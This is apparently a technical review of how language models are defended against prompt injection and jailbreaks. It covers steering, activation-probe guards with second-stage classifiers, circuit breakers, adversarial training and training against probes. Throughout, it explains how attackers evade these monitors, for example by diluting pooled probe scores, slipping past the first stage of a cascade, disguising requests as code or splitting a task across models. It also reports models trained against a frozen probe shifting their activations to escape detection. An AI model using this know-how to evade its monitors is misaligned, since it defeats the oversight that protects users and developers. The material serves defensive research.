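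AGRI's failures on Qwen3 seem to come largely from the intervention, so they probably aren't evidence that an attacker can defeat a gate. Russinovich reports that the probe often fired and the system added the warning, but the model carried out the attack anyway. About 86% of the success rate came from AutoDojo's starting texts, before any rewriting. A more effective intervention with the same probe might have given a very different result.

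### When the gate is worth having

A rough calculation shows what a gate could offer CounterSteer. Suppose its edit on gpt-oss-20b ran only when a probe fired, and the probe caught 90% of injections and flagged 5% of ordinary tasks. If missed injections were as likely to work as any others, attack success on the fixed AgentDojo cases would be

0.1 × 47.5% + 0.9 × 7.9% = 11.9%

compared with 7.9% for constant steering. The loss of ordinary tasks would fall from 5.6% to about 0.3%, assuming that the flagged tasks were no more sensitive to steering than the rest. Many operators would accept that exchange if attackers couldn't influence the probe. But an attacker who could reliably keep the gate closed would succeed 47.5% of the time, as if there were no defence.

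The calculation also assumes that false alarms are rare, which can be difficult to combine with good detection. In Russinovich's tests of two text classifiers, PIGuard wrongly flagged 56% of harmless tool messages on gpt-oss-20b, which left the agent with 58.2% of its ordinary performance. PromptGuard 2 flagged none of 178 harmless messages, but AutoDojo succeeded against it 52.7% of the time. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that activation probes may offer a better balance, but it is unknown how well they would hold up against an attacker trying to evade them.

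Constant steering has no yes-or-no decision for the attacker to flip, so an input that slightly weakens the steering still leaves most of it in place. This advantage is limited because the model's behaviour can change abruptly even when the steering strength doesn't. For example, successful attacks rose from 5 to 31 after a one-fifth cut in steering strength.

Always-on steering also applies the same strength to every input, which forces a compromise between blocking attacks and preserving performance on ordinary tasks. In one series of tests on Qwen3, raising the strength from 12 to 14 units cut successful attacks from 17 to 6 out of 180, but increased the loss on ordinary tasks from 5.4 to 19.6 percentage points. A gate could reserve the higher strength for suspicious inputs.

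Much of this drop in task completion may be unrelated to suppressing instructions. In earlier tests on gpt-oss-20b, two random vectors of the same size lowered ordinary task completion by 21.8 and 27.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted vector. Changing every activation by that much seems to be harmful in itself, so a better direction might not reduce the harm from constant steering by much.

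### Why tool output suits constant steering

Constant steering works better for tool output than it would for ordinary user requests. An agent usually needs facts rather than instructions from a web page or an email, so steering it not to treat the text as instructions should leave most of the useful content intact. The same edit would remove what the agent most needs from a user's request, which is the instruction itself. Steering every request towards refusal has a similar problem, since most requests deserve an answer.

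The software's record of which tokens came from tools also works as a gate. It limits the steering to text that an outsider may have written, so a request with no tool results runs exactly as it would without CounterSteer. Unlike a probe's score, this record doesn't depend on the activations, so an attacker can't change it by rewording an email. A record like this can't be used to separate harmful user requests from harmless ones, because both arrive through the same channel.

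Steering doesn't perfectly separate information from instructions. Russinovich placed standard test questions inside steered tool output on gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy stayed at 91.2% on 250 maths problems, but fell from 81.0% to 70.2% on 500 multiple-choice questions and from 67.2% to 52.0% on 250 tasks that required following detailed instructions. The drop in instruction following is unsurprising, since the edit is meant to suppress instructions, but the multiple-choice result suggests that the edit can also interfere with comparing options in a document.

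The record also covers only text that the software marks as tool output. If a user pastes a malicious web page into their own message, CounterSteer doesn't steer that text. Nor does it directly steer an injected instruction that the model repeats in its reasoning. Russinovich tried to test attacks that rely on this repetition, but they succeeded too rarely without the defence to show whether CounterSteer stops them.

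A more common difficulty is a request that lets a document decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 54.2% of the time when the user let the retrieved content determine the action, compared with 17.3% when the request fully specified the action. For a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", the agent has to follow instructions in the document. Constant steering then suppresses behavior the user wants, while a gate would have to distinguish the user's tasks from ones an attacker has added.

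## Activation probes as guards in deployed systems

A probe can also protect a model without any steering. When the probe's score is too high, the system can block the reply or run a slower, more compute-intensive classifier as a second check. The probe's direction only has to detect harm, so it can be useful even if steering along it would have little effect on the model. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed account of probes for their commercial models. Both got their best results by pairing a probe with a second classifier.

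### From token scores to a decision

As the model processes a conversation, the probe scores each token's activation, and a pooling rule, such as a mean or a maximum, combines the scores. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the reply or sends the conversation to a second classifier, usually another language model that reads the text.

Referring flagged requests to a second classifier is useful because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 97% of harmful requests and flags 1.2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will flag about 120 harmless ones and, on average, one harmful one. Blocking every flagged request would therefore reject about 120 legitimate requests to stop one attack. A second classifier can clear most of the 120, and it adds little compute because it runs on only about 1% of requests.

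This arrangement is called a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give its cost as

total cost = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the guarded model, the second classifier costs 25% as much and f is 5%, the whole guard costs 1.35%. Nearly all of that is the second stage.

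### Anthropic's probe and its second stage

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a guard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations from every layer, joined into one long vector. They estimate that a probe like this on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

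The probe scores the conversation continuously, including the reply as the model writes it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

The researchers made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token could not decide the result. They also weighted the training loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) at each position t by

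wₜ ∝ exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A position with a score of 4 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, but a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is very costly. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best.

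In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so it only needs to store one number.

The second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, trained to classify exchanges. It reads the reply together with the prompt, because testers had found that a disguised reply could look harmless on its own. For exchanges that reach this stage, the final score is

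z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The combination worked better than either part alone in tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. This suggests that reading activations adds information that a text classifier misses.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the guard on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it refuse any queries. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, which it would have refused in normal operation. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% isn't a false-positive rate.

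Human testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a single attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the system with three earlier ones and shows compute relative to the oldest.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Compute |
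|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system clearly saves compute, using about 40 times less than the single classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Its gain in robustness is much less certain. If it had the same underlying rate of vulnerabilities as the cascade without a probe, testers would still have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and payments also changed between some tests.

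Refusals were slightly higher with the probe than with the two previous systems. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the new system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the normal detail. This is encouraging, but a bounty programme can miss such jailbreaks. Participants had also found none for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

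### Why long prompts defeated earlier probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's probe, theirs read only the input, not the reply. The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the harmless long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000. Training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

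If a probe averages over all tokens, a 90-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only a ten-thousandth of the result. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but their share of the total still shrinks as the prompt grows. If each of 100 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they have 99% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10% in one with 900,000.

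MultiMax, one of the new designs, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small network transforms each token's activation, several learned vectors score the result, and the probe sums each vector's highest score across all tokens. Extra harmless text can't lower the total, but it can raise it, because each added token might score high by chance.

The design that the team chose for further tests is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and takes the highest:

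score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and both sums cover the ten tokens ending at t. A harmful passage is never averaged with the rest of the prompt, and a single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax.

The table gives results, as percentages, for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The harmless conversations were all about cybersecurity.

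| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 3.3 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe, MultiMax pooling | 44.0 | 0.0 | 70.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
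| Highest ten-token window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The windowed probe solved most of the length problem, with few misses and few false alarms on long prompts. (The paper says at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but the attention probe here raised none and missed most of the attacks.)

Conversations that became harmful over several turns were harder to detect. The windowed probe missed about a quarter of them, roughly twice as many as Flash. The two probes that missed the fewest also flagged most of the harmless conversations. These false-alarm rates are rough because the percentages imply a test set of only 61 harmless conversations.

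The last column comes from a test that the paper calls adaptive red teaming, though the attacker was weaker than that name suggests. Another Gemini model rewrote each harmful request once, without feedback from the probe, and an automated judge checked that the reply was still harmful. An earlier version, in which the attacker received feedback and tried again, had done no better. The windowed probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests.

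These rates depend on both the probe and the threshold. When choosing the threshold, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also flagged more users.

In a cascade, the probe decides cases where its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the rest. Referring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and one version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

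The probes Google later deployed in Gemini also target cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues' argument that doing so is extremely difficult. There seems to be no comparable later account of how Google's probes have performed.

### What pooling and cascades change for an attacker

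The rule for pooling token scores determines what an attacker has to do to evade a probe. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the mean is above 0. A 50-token harmful request has a mean of 4 on its own, but an attacker can evade the probe without changing the request by adding 200 harmless tokens, which lower the mean to 0.

If a probe uses the maximum token score, the attacker has to lower the score of every harmful token, which probably means rewording the request and may spoil the answer. However, using the maximum also causes more false alarms. MultiMax pooling on the attention probe flagged 1.9% of short harmless prompts and 44.0% of long harmless prompts.

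Averaging over a short window still allows a little dilution. Under a 16-token average, a single token with a score of 8 among tokens at −1 gives −0.44, while four such tokens give 1.25. An attacker would struggle to fit a useful harmful answer into one or two tokens, so this weakness is probably minor. A more serious weakness is that a request's harm can depend on parts that are far apart, so no single window looks suspicious. Attention may combine the parts in later activations, but the probe still has to recognise the result.

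A cascade adds a different weakness, because a harmful input that the first stage fails to flag never reaches the second. If the first stage refers 90% of harmful inputs and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues found that cascades sometimes outperformed their second stage alone on a fixed test set, but warned that this might not hold against attackers who find the first stage easier to fool. They had not tested their probes against such attackers.

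A low referral threshold is the main protection. Anthropic's January system refers about 110 exchanges to the second stage for each one it flags, so an attacker avoiding referral has to stay out of the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic, which is much harder than staying out of the top 0.05%.

The weighted score gives the probe a second influence on the result. Suppose a referred exchange has a classifier score of 2 and the final threshold is 0. If the probe's score is −1, the final score is 0.35 and the system flags the exchange. If the probe's score is −2, the final score is −0.2 and the system doesn't flag it. An attacker who can only partly fool the probe may therefore still benefit. The same weighting helps the defence when a disguise fools the text classifier but not the probe.

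### A threshold may not work on other prompts

A probe can rank prompts well and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose unsafe prompts score 3 on average and safe ones −1 in one dataset, but 1 and −3 in another. The AUROC could be the same for both, since the gap is the same. But a threshold of 2 would catch most unsafe prompts in the first dataset and few in the second.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) found a shift of this kind in four open models. Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions use the same alarming words. One safe question asks how to "kill" a computer process. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public benchmark.

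The probes also had trouble with harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions and 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. This may be partly because they respond to wording. Their AUROCs were higher than a text-only classifier's by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench.

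Providers replace their models often, so Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models trained from the original. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The threshold was less stable, and on the successors trained to reason, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless.

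These probes were trained on a few hundred prompts and read a single layer, so their error rates are weak evidence about those of Google's or Anthropic's probes. An operator should recalibrate the threshold after a change of model or traffic, because a threshold tuned on one kind of attack may be far too high to detect another.

### Anthropic's guards later in 2026

Anthropic extended the two-stage design to cybersecurity, where it is especially difficult to tell attackers from legitimate users. SC Media reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, screened activations first and then used a classifier for the final decision. The system sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm often led to a worse answer rather than no answer.

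The Hacker News (2026) reported that this fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable to the January rate of 0.05%, which was the share of single queries that a guard flagged for weapons topics. The newer figure covers all fallbacks, and a session can contain many queries. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak.

Outside researchers still got past the safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, an Amazon report described a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. The result doesn't show whether the probe or the classifier failed.

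The report prompted a US export-control directive, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the new safeguards the model returned with. In a related post, Anthropic says it had set a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a request is blocked unless it looks very clearly safe. The company accepts that this stops some legitimate work, such as debugging and fixing known vulnerabilities.

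Anthropic later reduced some of these false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, which suggests that the original boundary had caught a lot of harmless use.

The next version, Fable 5.1, kept the two-stage cyber guard. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, the probe sends any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to the second stage. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, and an attacker has to hide the subject of the request as well as its purpose. However, much more legitimate traffic goes to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar topic filter for biology.

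Anthropic tested the complete guard with an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, see when it had been blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, and its guard raised fewer false alarms. That guard still raised more false alarms than the one on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in this field.

External testers also had little success. One firm, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without obtaining a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did obtain one by also using a second, weaker model, with Fable 5.1 contributing only material that looked defensive, educational or generic. A guard that judges each conversation by its contents can't detect a purpose that no single conversation reveals, whatever its pooling rule or threshold.

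### From the laboratory to the product

Research since 2024 has shown that attackers with strong access to a model can evade many kinds of activation monitor. The company tests described here all gave the attacker less access, so these tests are better evidence about outsiders using a product than about someone who has obtained the model's weights.

The biggest difference is that an attacker without the weights can't calculate gradients. A customer sees only the reply, or a notice that the system has blocked it or moved the request to another model, and can't tell from this how close the score was to the threshold or which stage caused a block. An attacker could develop an attack on an open model, but it would then have to work on a different model with a different probe.

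Attackers are also limited by the number of queries they can make. The standard GCG search needs 256,000 model queries to produce one suffix, more than all the attempts in the red-teaming of Anthropic's January system. In a laboratory, those queries take only computing time, but on a commercial service each one costs money and leaves a record, and many of the failed ones may trigger the guard.

A provider can use these records to ban an account, even if no single request would justify it. An attack that needs 1,000 flagged attempts may be impractical for a customer who loses the account after ten, and researchers will miss this if they count only whether an attack eventually succeeds. Bans protect less against someone who can open many accounts. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes presumably did not risk a ban for trying, so in this respect their task was easier than a real attacker's.

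Providers can also review conversations afterwards. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic checked recent usage and reported no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, according to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek. This was Anthropic's own assessment, and a review can miss the same disguised requests as the live guard.

Finally, the probe is only one of several defenses. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. An attack that gets past them must still produce a useful answer, and disguising it can make that difficult. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers may find other disguises that reduce accuracy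 less.

The layers may add less protection than expected, because one way of disguising a request may fool several of them at once, particularly if they were trained on similar examples. A probe and a text classifier that make different mistakes give more protection than two similar classifiers, but it is hard to tell from recorded jailbreaks how different their mistakes would remain under a determined attack.

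## Training models so that the signals are harder to manipulate

An input that evades an external guard's probe reaches an unprotected model. Developers can instead train the protection into the weights, which leaves no gate or steering vector for an attacker to target. The model still has to detect harm from activations that the attacker influences, so this training may make manipulation harder but can't rule it out.

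### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop a model from producing harmful text even after a jailbreak has got past its refusals. Their method runs the original model and the one in training on the same text. If h_old and h_new are the two models' activations at a chosen layer, training minimises

max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful replies

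|h_new − h_old| on harmless conversations and refusals

The first term reaches zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. If the original activation is (3, 4), the term is 1 when the new activation is also (3, 4) and 0 when it is (4, −3). Harmful text therefore stops producing the activations that the original model would have used to continue it. The second term keeps other activations where they were. Neither term specifies what the model should write instead of a harmful answer, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model tends to write gibberish.

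The original tests measured attack success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. For prefilled responses, it fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on a conversation test hardly changed, but refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and stopped the reply if a probe flagged any token. With over-refusal held about equal, attacks on Llama succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe, 6.8% against a small neural network and 3.1% against circuit breakers, averaged over five conditions. This comparison probably makes the probes look more robust than they are, because the attacks were not designed to evade them, whereas an attack that uses the gradients of a retrained model automatically accounts for the retraining.

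The circuit breakers paper reported strong resistance even to attacks that adjust embeddings directly. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) later found that improved embedding attacks defeated both released models. These attacks give much more control than typing a prompt, because someone running Llama 3 8B can freely set all 81,920 numbers in 20 embeddings instead of choosing 20 tokens.

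The finding does not establish how well circuit breakers resist text-based attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and other defences with adaptive attacks, and most of the defences failed.

### Refusing without the usual signal

Since many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, a model might be more robust if it learned to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, built this situation into training. On some harmful requests, their method subtracts the refusal direction r from the activations at every layer, and the model has to produce a refusal anyway. At any one layer, subtracting r from the average harmful activation gives

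mean(harmful) − r = mean(harmless)

so the model has to find other features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the method recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The finished model runs without any subtraction.

Latent adversarial training is less specific about what the attack will do. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each training step has two parts:

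1. Find the change δ to the prompt's activations, with |δ| ≤ ε, that makes a harmful reply most likely.
2. Update the weights to make a refusal more likely despite δ.

A gradient search finds δ, and ε limits its size. They used four layers, with a separate limit at each.

Refusal feature training covers a large shift along one direction, while latent adversarial training covers small shifts in any direction, but only at four layers and at the prompt's tokens. Neither method covers a jailbreak that causes a large shift along some other direction. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) combines the two ideas by using the removal of selected refusal features as the perturbation.

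Both methods made text attacks less successful. In Yu and colleagues' tests on 400 harmful requests, refusal feature training cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 27.1% to 13.3%. The rate for PAIR, where another model rewrites the request, fell from 29.9% to 11.5%. General knowledge scores fell by less than one point. Some of the remaining failures involved replies in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to computing the refusal direction from a narrow set of instructions.

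Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with similar training on embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of prefilled responses fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, averaged over three training runs. Ordinary refusal training accounted for most of this improvement, since it lowered the two rates to 3.9% and 13.5% without adversarial perturbations. General knowledge accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with the perturbations but didn't fall with refusal training alone.

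### Later tests

In 2025, Xie and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, DeepRefusal. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. Each rate is a percentage of about 500 requests, except for the suffix attack, which used up to 100 requests.

| Training | Suffix | Prefilled response | Request disguised as code | Own refusal direction removed | Original model's direction removed |
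|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 1.2 | 48.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The third column shows the most relevant weakness for an attacker who can only write prompts. Disguising a request as code succeeded almost half the time against both of the 2024 methods, even though the attack was published before these tests and doesn't adapt to the defence.

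The attacks in the last two columns require access to the model's activations. Latent adversarial training gave almost no protection against them, perhaps because removing a whole direction at every layer is a larger change than any used in training. With circuit breakers, removing the direction measured in the defended model hardly worked, but removing the one measured in the original model succeeded 48.0% of the time. The first attack may have failed only because training had made the direction harder to measure, so its low success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

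DeepRefusal resembles Yu and colleagues' method, but it removes a fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens. It also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply. Its training included versions of the prefilled-response and direction-removal tests, so its result on the code attack is more informative than its results on those two tests. On Mistral 7B, however, the code attack succeeded 73.5% of the time. After DeepRefusal training, Llama also wrongly refused 28.5% of 200 harmless prompts.

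Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do. Removing the direction then succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% in Yu and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B. This is a good reason to treat the 10.4% with caution, although it isn't an exact replication because the training and judges differed.

Latent adversarial training may concentrate refusal in fewer directions, which is a possible weakness. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied an earlier version, which perturbs a single layer, to Llama 2 7B. Two directions then accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, up from 54%. After they removed the model's own refusal direction, it refused 16.9% of 520 requests, compared with 20.4% for the original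 model. That difference could be due to chance, but the training clearly brought no large improvement. A model trained with perturbed embeddings refused 38.1%.

More varied training data may have the opposite effect. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a model with 1 billion parameters and linked easily removed refusals to training examples that all begin in much the same way. Varied openings can raise the stable rank of the changes that training makes to activations. Stable rank measures how many directions share a signal. It is 1 if one direction carries the whole signal and 2 if two directions carry equal amounts. When stable rank is higher, removing one direction leaves more of the signal in place.

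It is unclear how much this matters for attacks made through prompts. In Xie and colleagues' tests of latent adversarial training, attacks that removed the model's own refusal direction succeeded 91.0% of the time, while the suffix attack succeeded 2.0% of the time.

### Training against a probe

A developer can also use a probe's score as the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tried this on two models that readily answered harmful requests. One was a version of Mistral 7B whose developer had not trained it to refuse, and the other was Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed.

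At each step, the model writes replies to harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe at layer 19 scores every token of the replies. A token with score z adds

max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss. A score of 3 costs 4, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. A second term discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

The results depended mainly on whether the probe changed during training. With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero while the replies stayed harmful. Suppose harmful replies score 3 and harmless ones −3. Training can remove the loss by shifting every activation until the scores are −1 and −7. The two groups are still 6 apart, but the probe no longer flags either. Plots of Llama's activations showed this kind of shift. In the other version, the researchers trained the probe further after each step, using the same labelled texts and the model's new activations.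 The boundary then moved with the activations, so a uniform shift no longer removed the loss.

The table covers a single linear probe and a "polytope", a set of 16 probes on non-linear features that flags a token if any probe fires. The StrongREJECT score is a judge's rating of how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 1, averaged over 40 harmful requests. It is not an attack success rate. The last three columns give accuracy on tests of knowledge (MMLU), maths (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval).

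| Model and training | StrongREJECT, suffix | StrongREJECT, prefilled response | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none added | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, frozen polytope | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
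| Llama, refusal removed | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Llama, frozen polytope | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama, updated polytope | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Updating the probe made a large difference, especially for prefilled responses. The standard Llama 3 8B, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.10 under the suffix attack and 0.59 with a prefilled response, so the updated polytope did better than ordinary safety training against both attacks.

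The suffix attack was a weak test, though. Without a suffix, the same requests scored 0.73 on the original Mistral and 0.76 on the Llama with refusal removed, so adding the suffix made the replies less harmful. For Llama trained with the updated linear probe, plain requests scored 0.22, which is higher than its score under either attack. The researchers acknowledge that neither attack adapted to the probe training.

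The utility scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the models. From each training run, they took the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original utility. The maths and instruction tests had only 100 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little.

The trained models hardly ever refused outright. Instead, they gave a harmless answer to a different question, left out the dangerous content or produced broken text, which was particularly common with Mistral. In one case, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked about building a bomb. The models refused at most 6% of 250 harmless prompts, but the scoring had no category for replies that misunderstood the question.

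The protection was also easy to lose. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the StrongREJECT score of the Llama trained with the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on plain requests, while standard Llama's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. An operator who customises such a model could remove its protection by accident.

### Whether the model learns to hide the signal

The frozen-probe result illustrates the main risk of this approach, which is that training may change the signals a detector measures without changing the model's behaviour. The developer would then have a harmful model that the detector does not flag. Earlier work cited in the study found that training on a detector's output can lead a model to evade the detector instead of behaving better, depending on the detector and the training method.

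To test for this, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models, and the results are good evidence that training didn't erase the signal. On Mistral, the best layer's AUROC was 0.88 before training, 0.87 after training against the updated probe and 0.85 after training against the updated polytope. On Llama, the figures were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.87. The researchers also applied the method to dishonesty in Qwen3 14B. The share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to 63% with the probe and 70% with the polytope, and new probes detected dishonesty about as well as before.

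However, the models trained against frozen probes passed the same test, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, even though their activations had evaded the original probe. The test shows that a developer with labelled examples can build a new detector, but not that an existing one would keep working. Anyone who trains a model this way would therefore need to refit and recalibrate its guards.

The main test also used replies from a public dataset, not the trained model's own. The training acted on what the model writes, so the model could still represent harm clearly when it reads someone else's text but less clearly when it writes its own. A guard that checks replies has to detect harm in the model's own writing. To test this, researchers would need to collect the harmful replies that the trained model still produces and check whether a probe flags them.

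No one searched for prompts that would get harmful answers past the new probes either, and a high AUROC on ordinary examples doesn't show that such prompts would be hard to find. The harmfulness training also lasted at most 50 steps, and the researchers leave open whether their results would hold under stronger optimisation.
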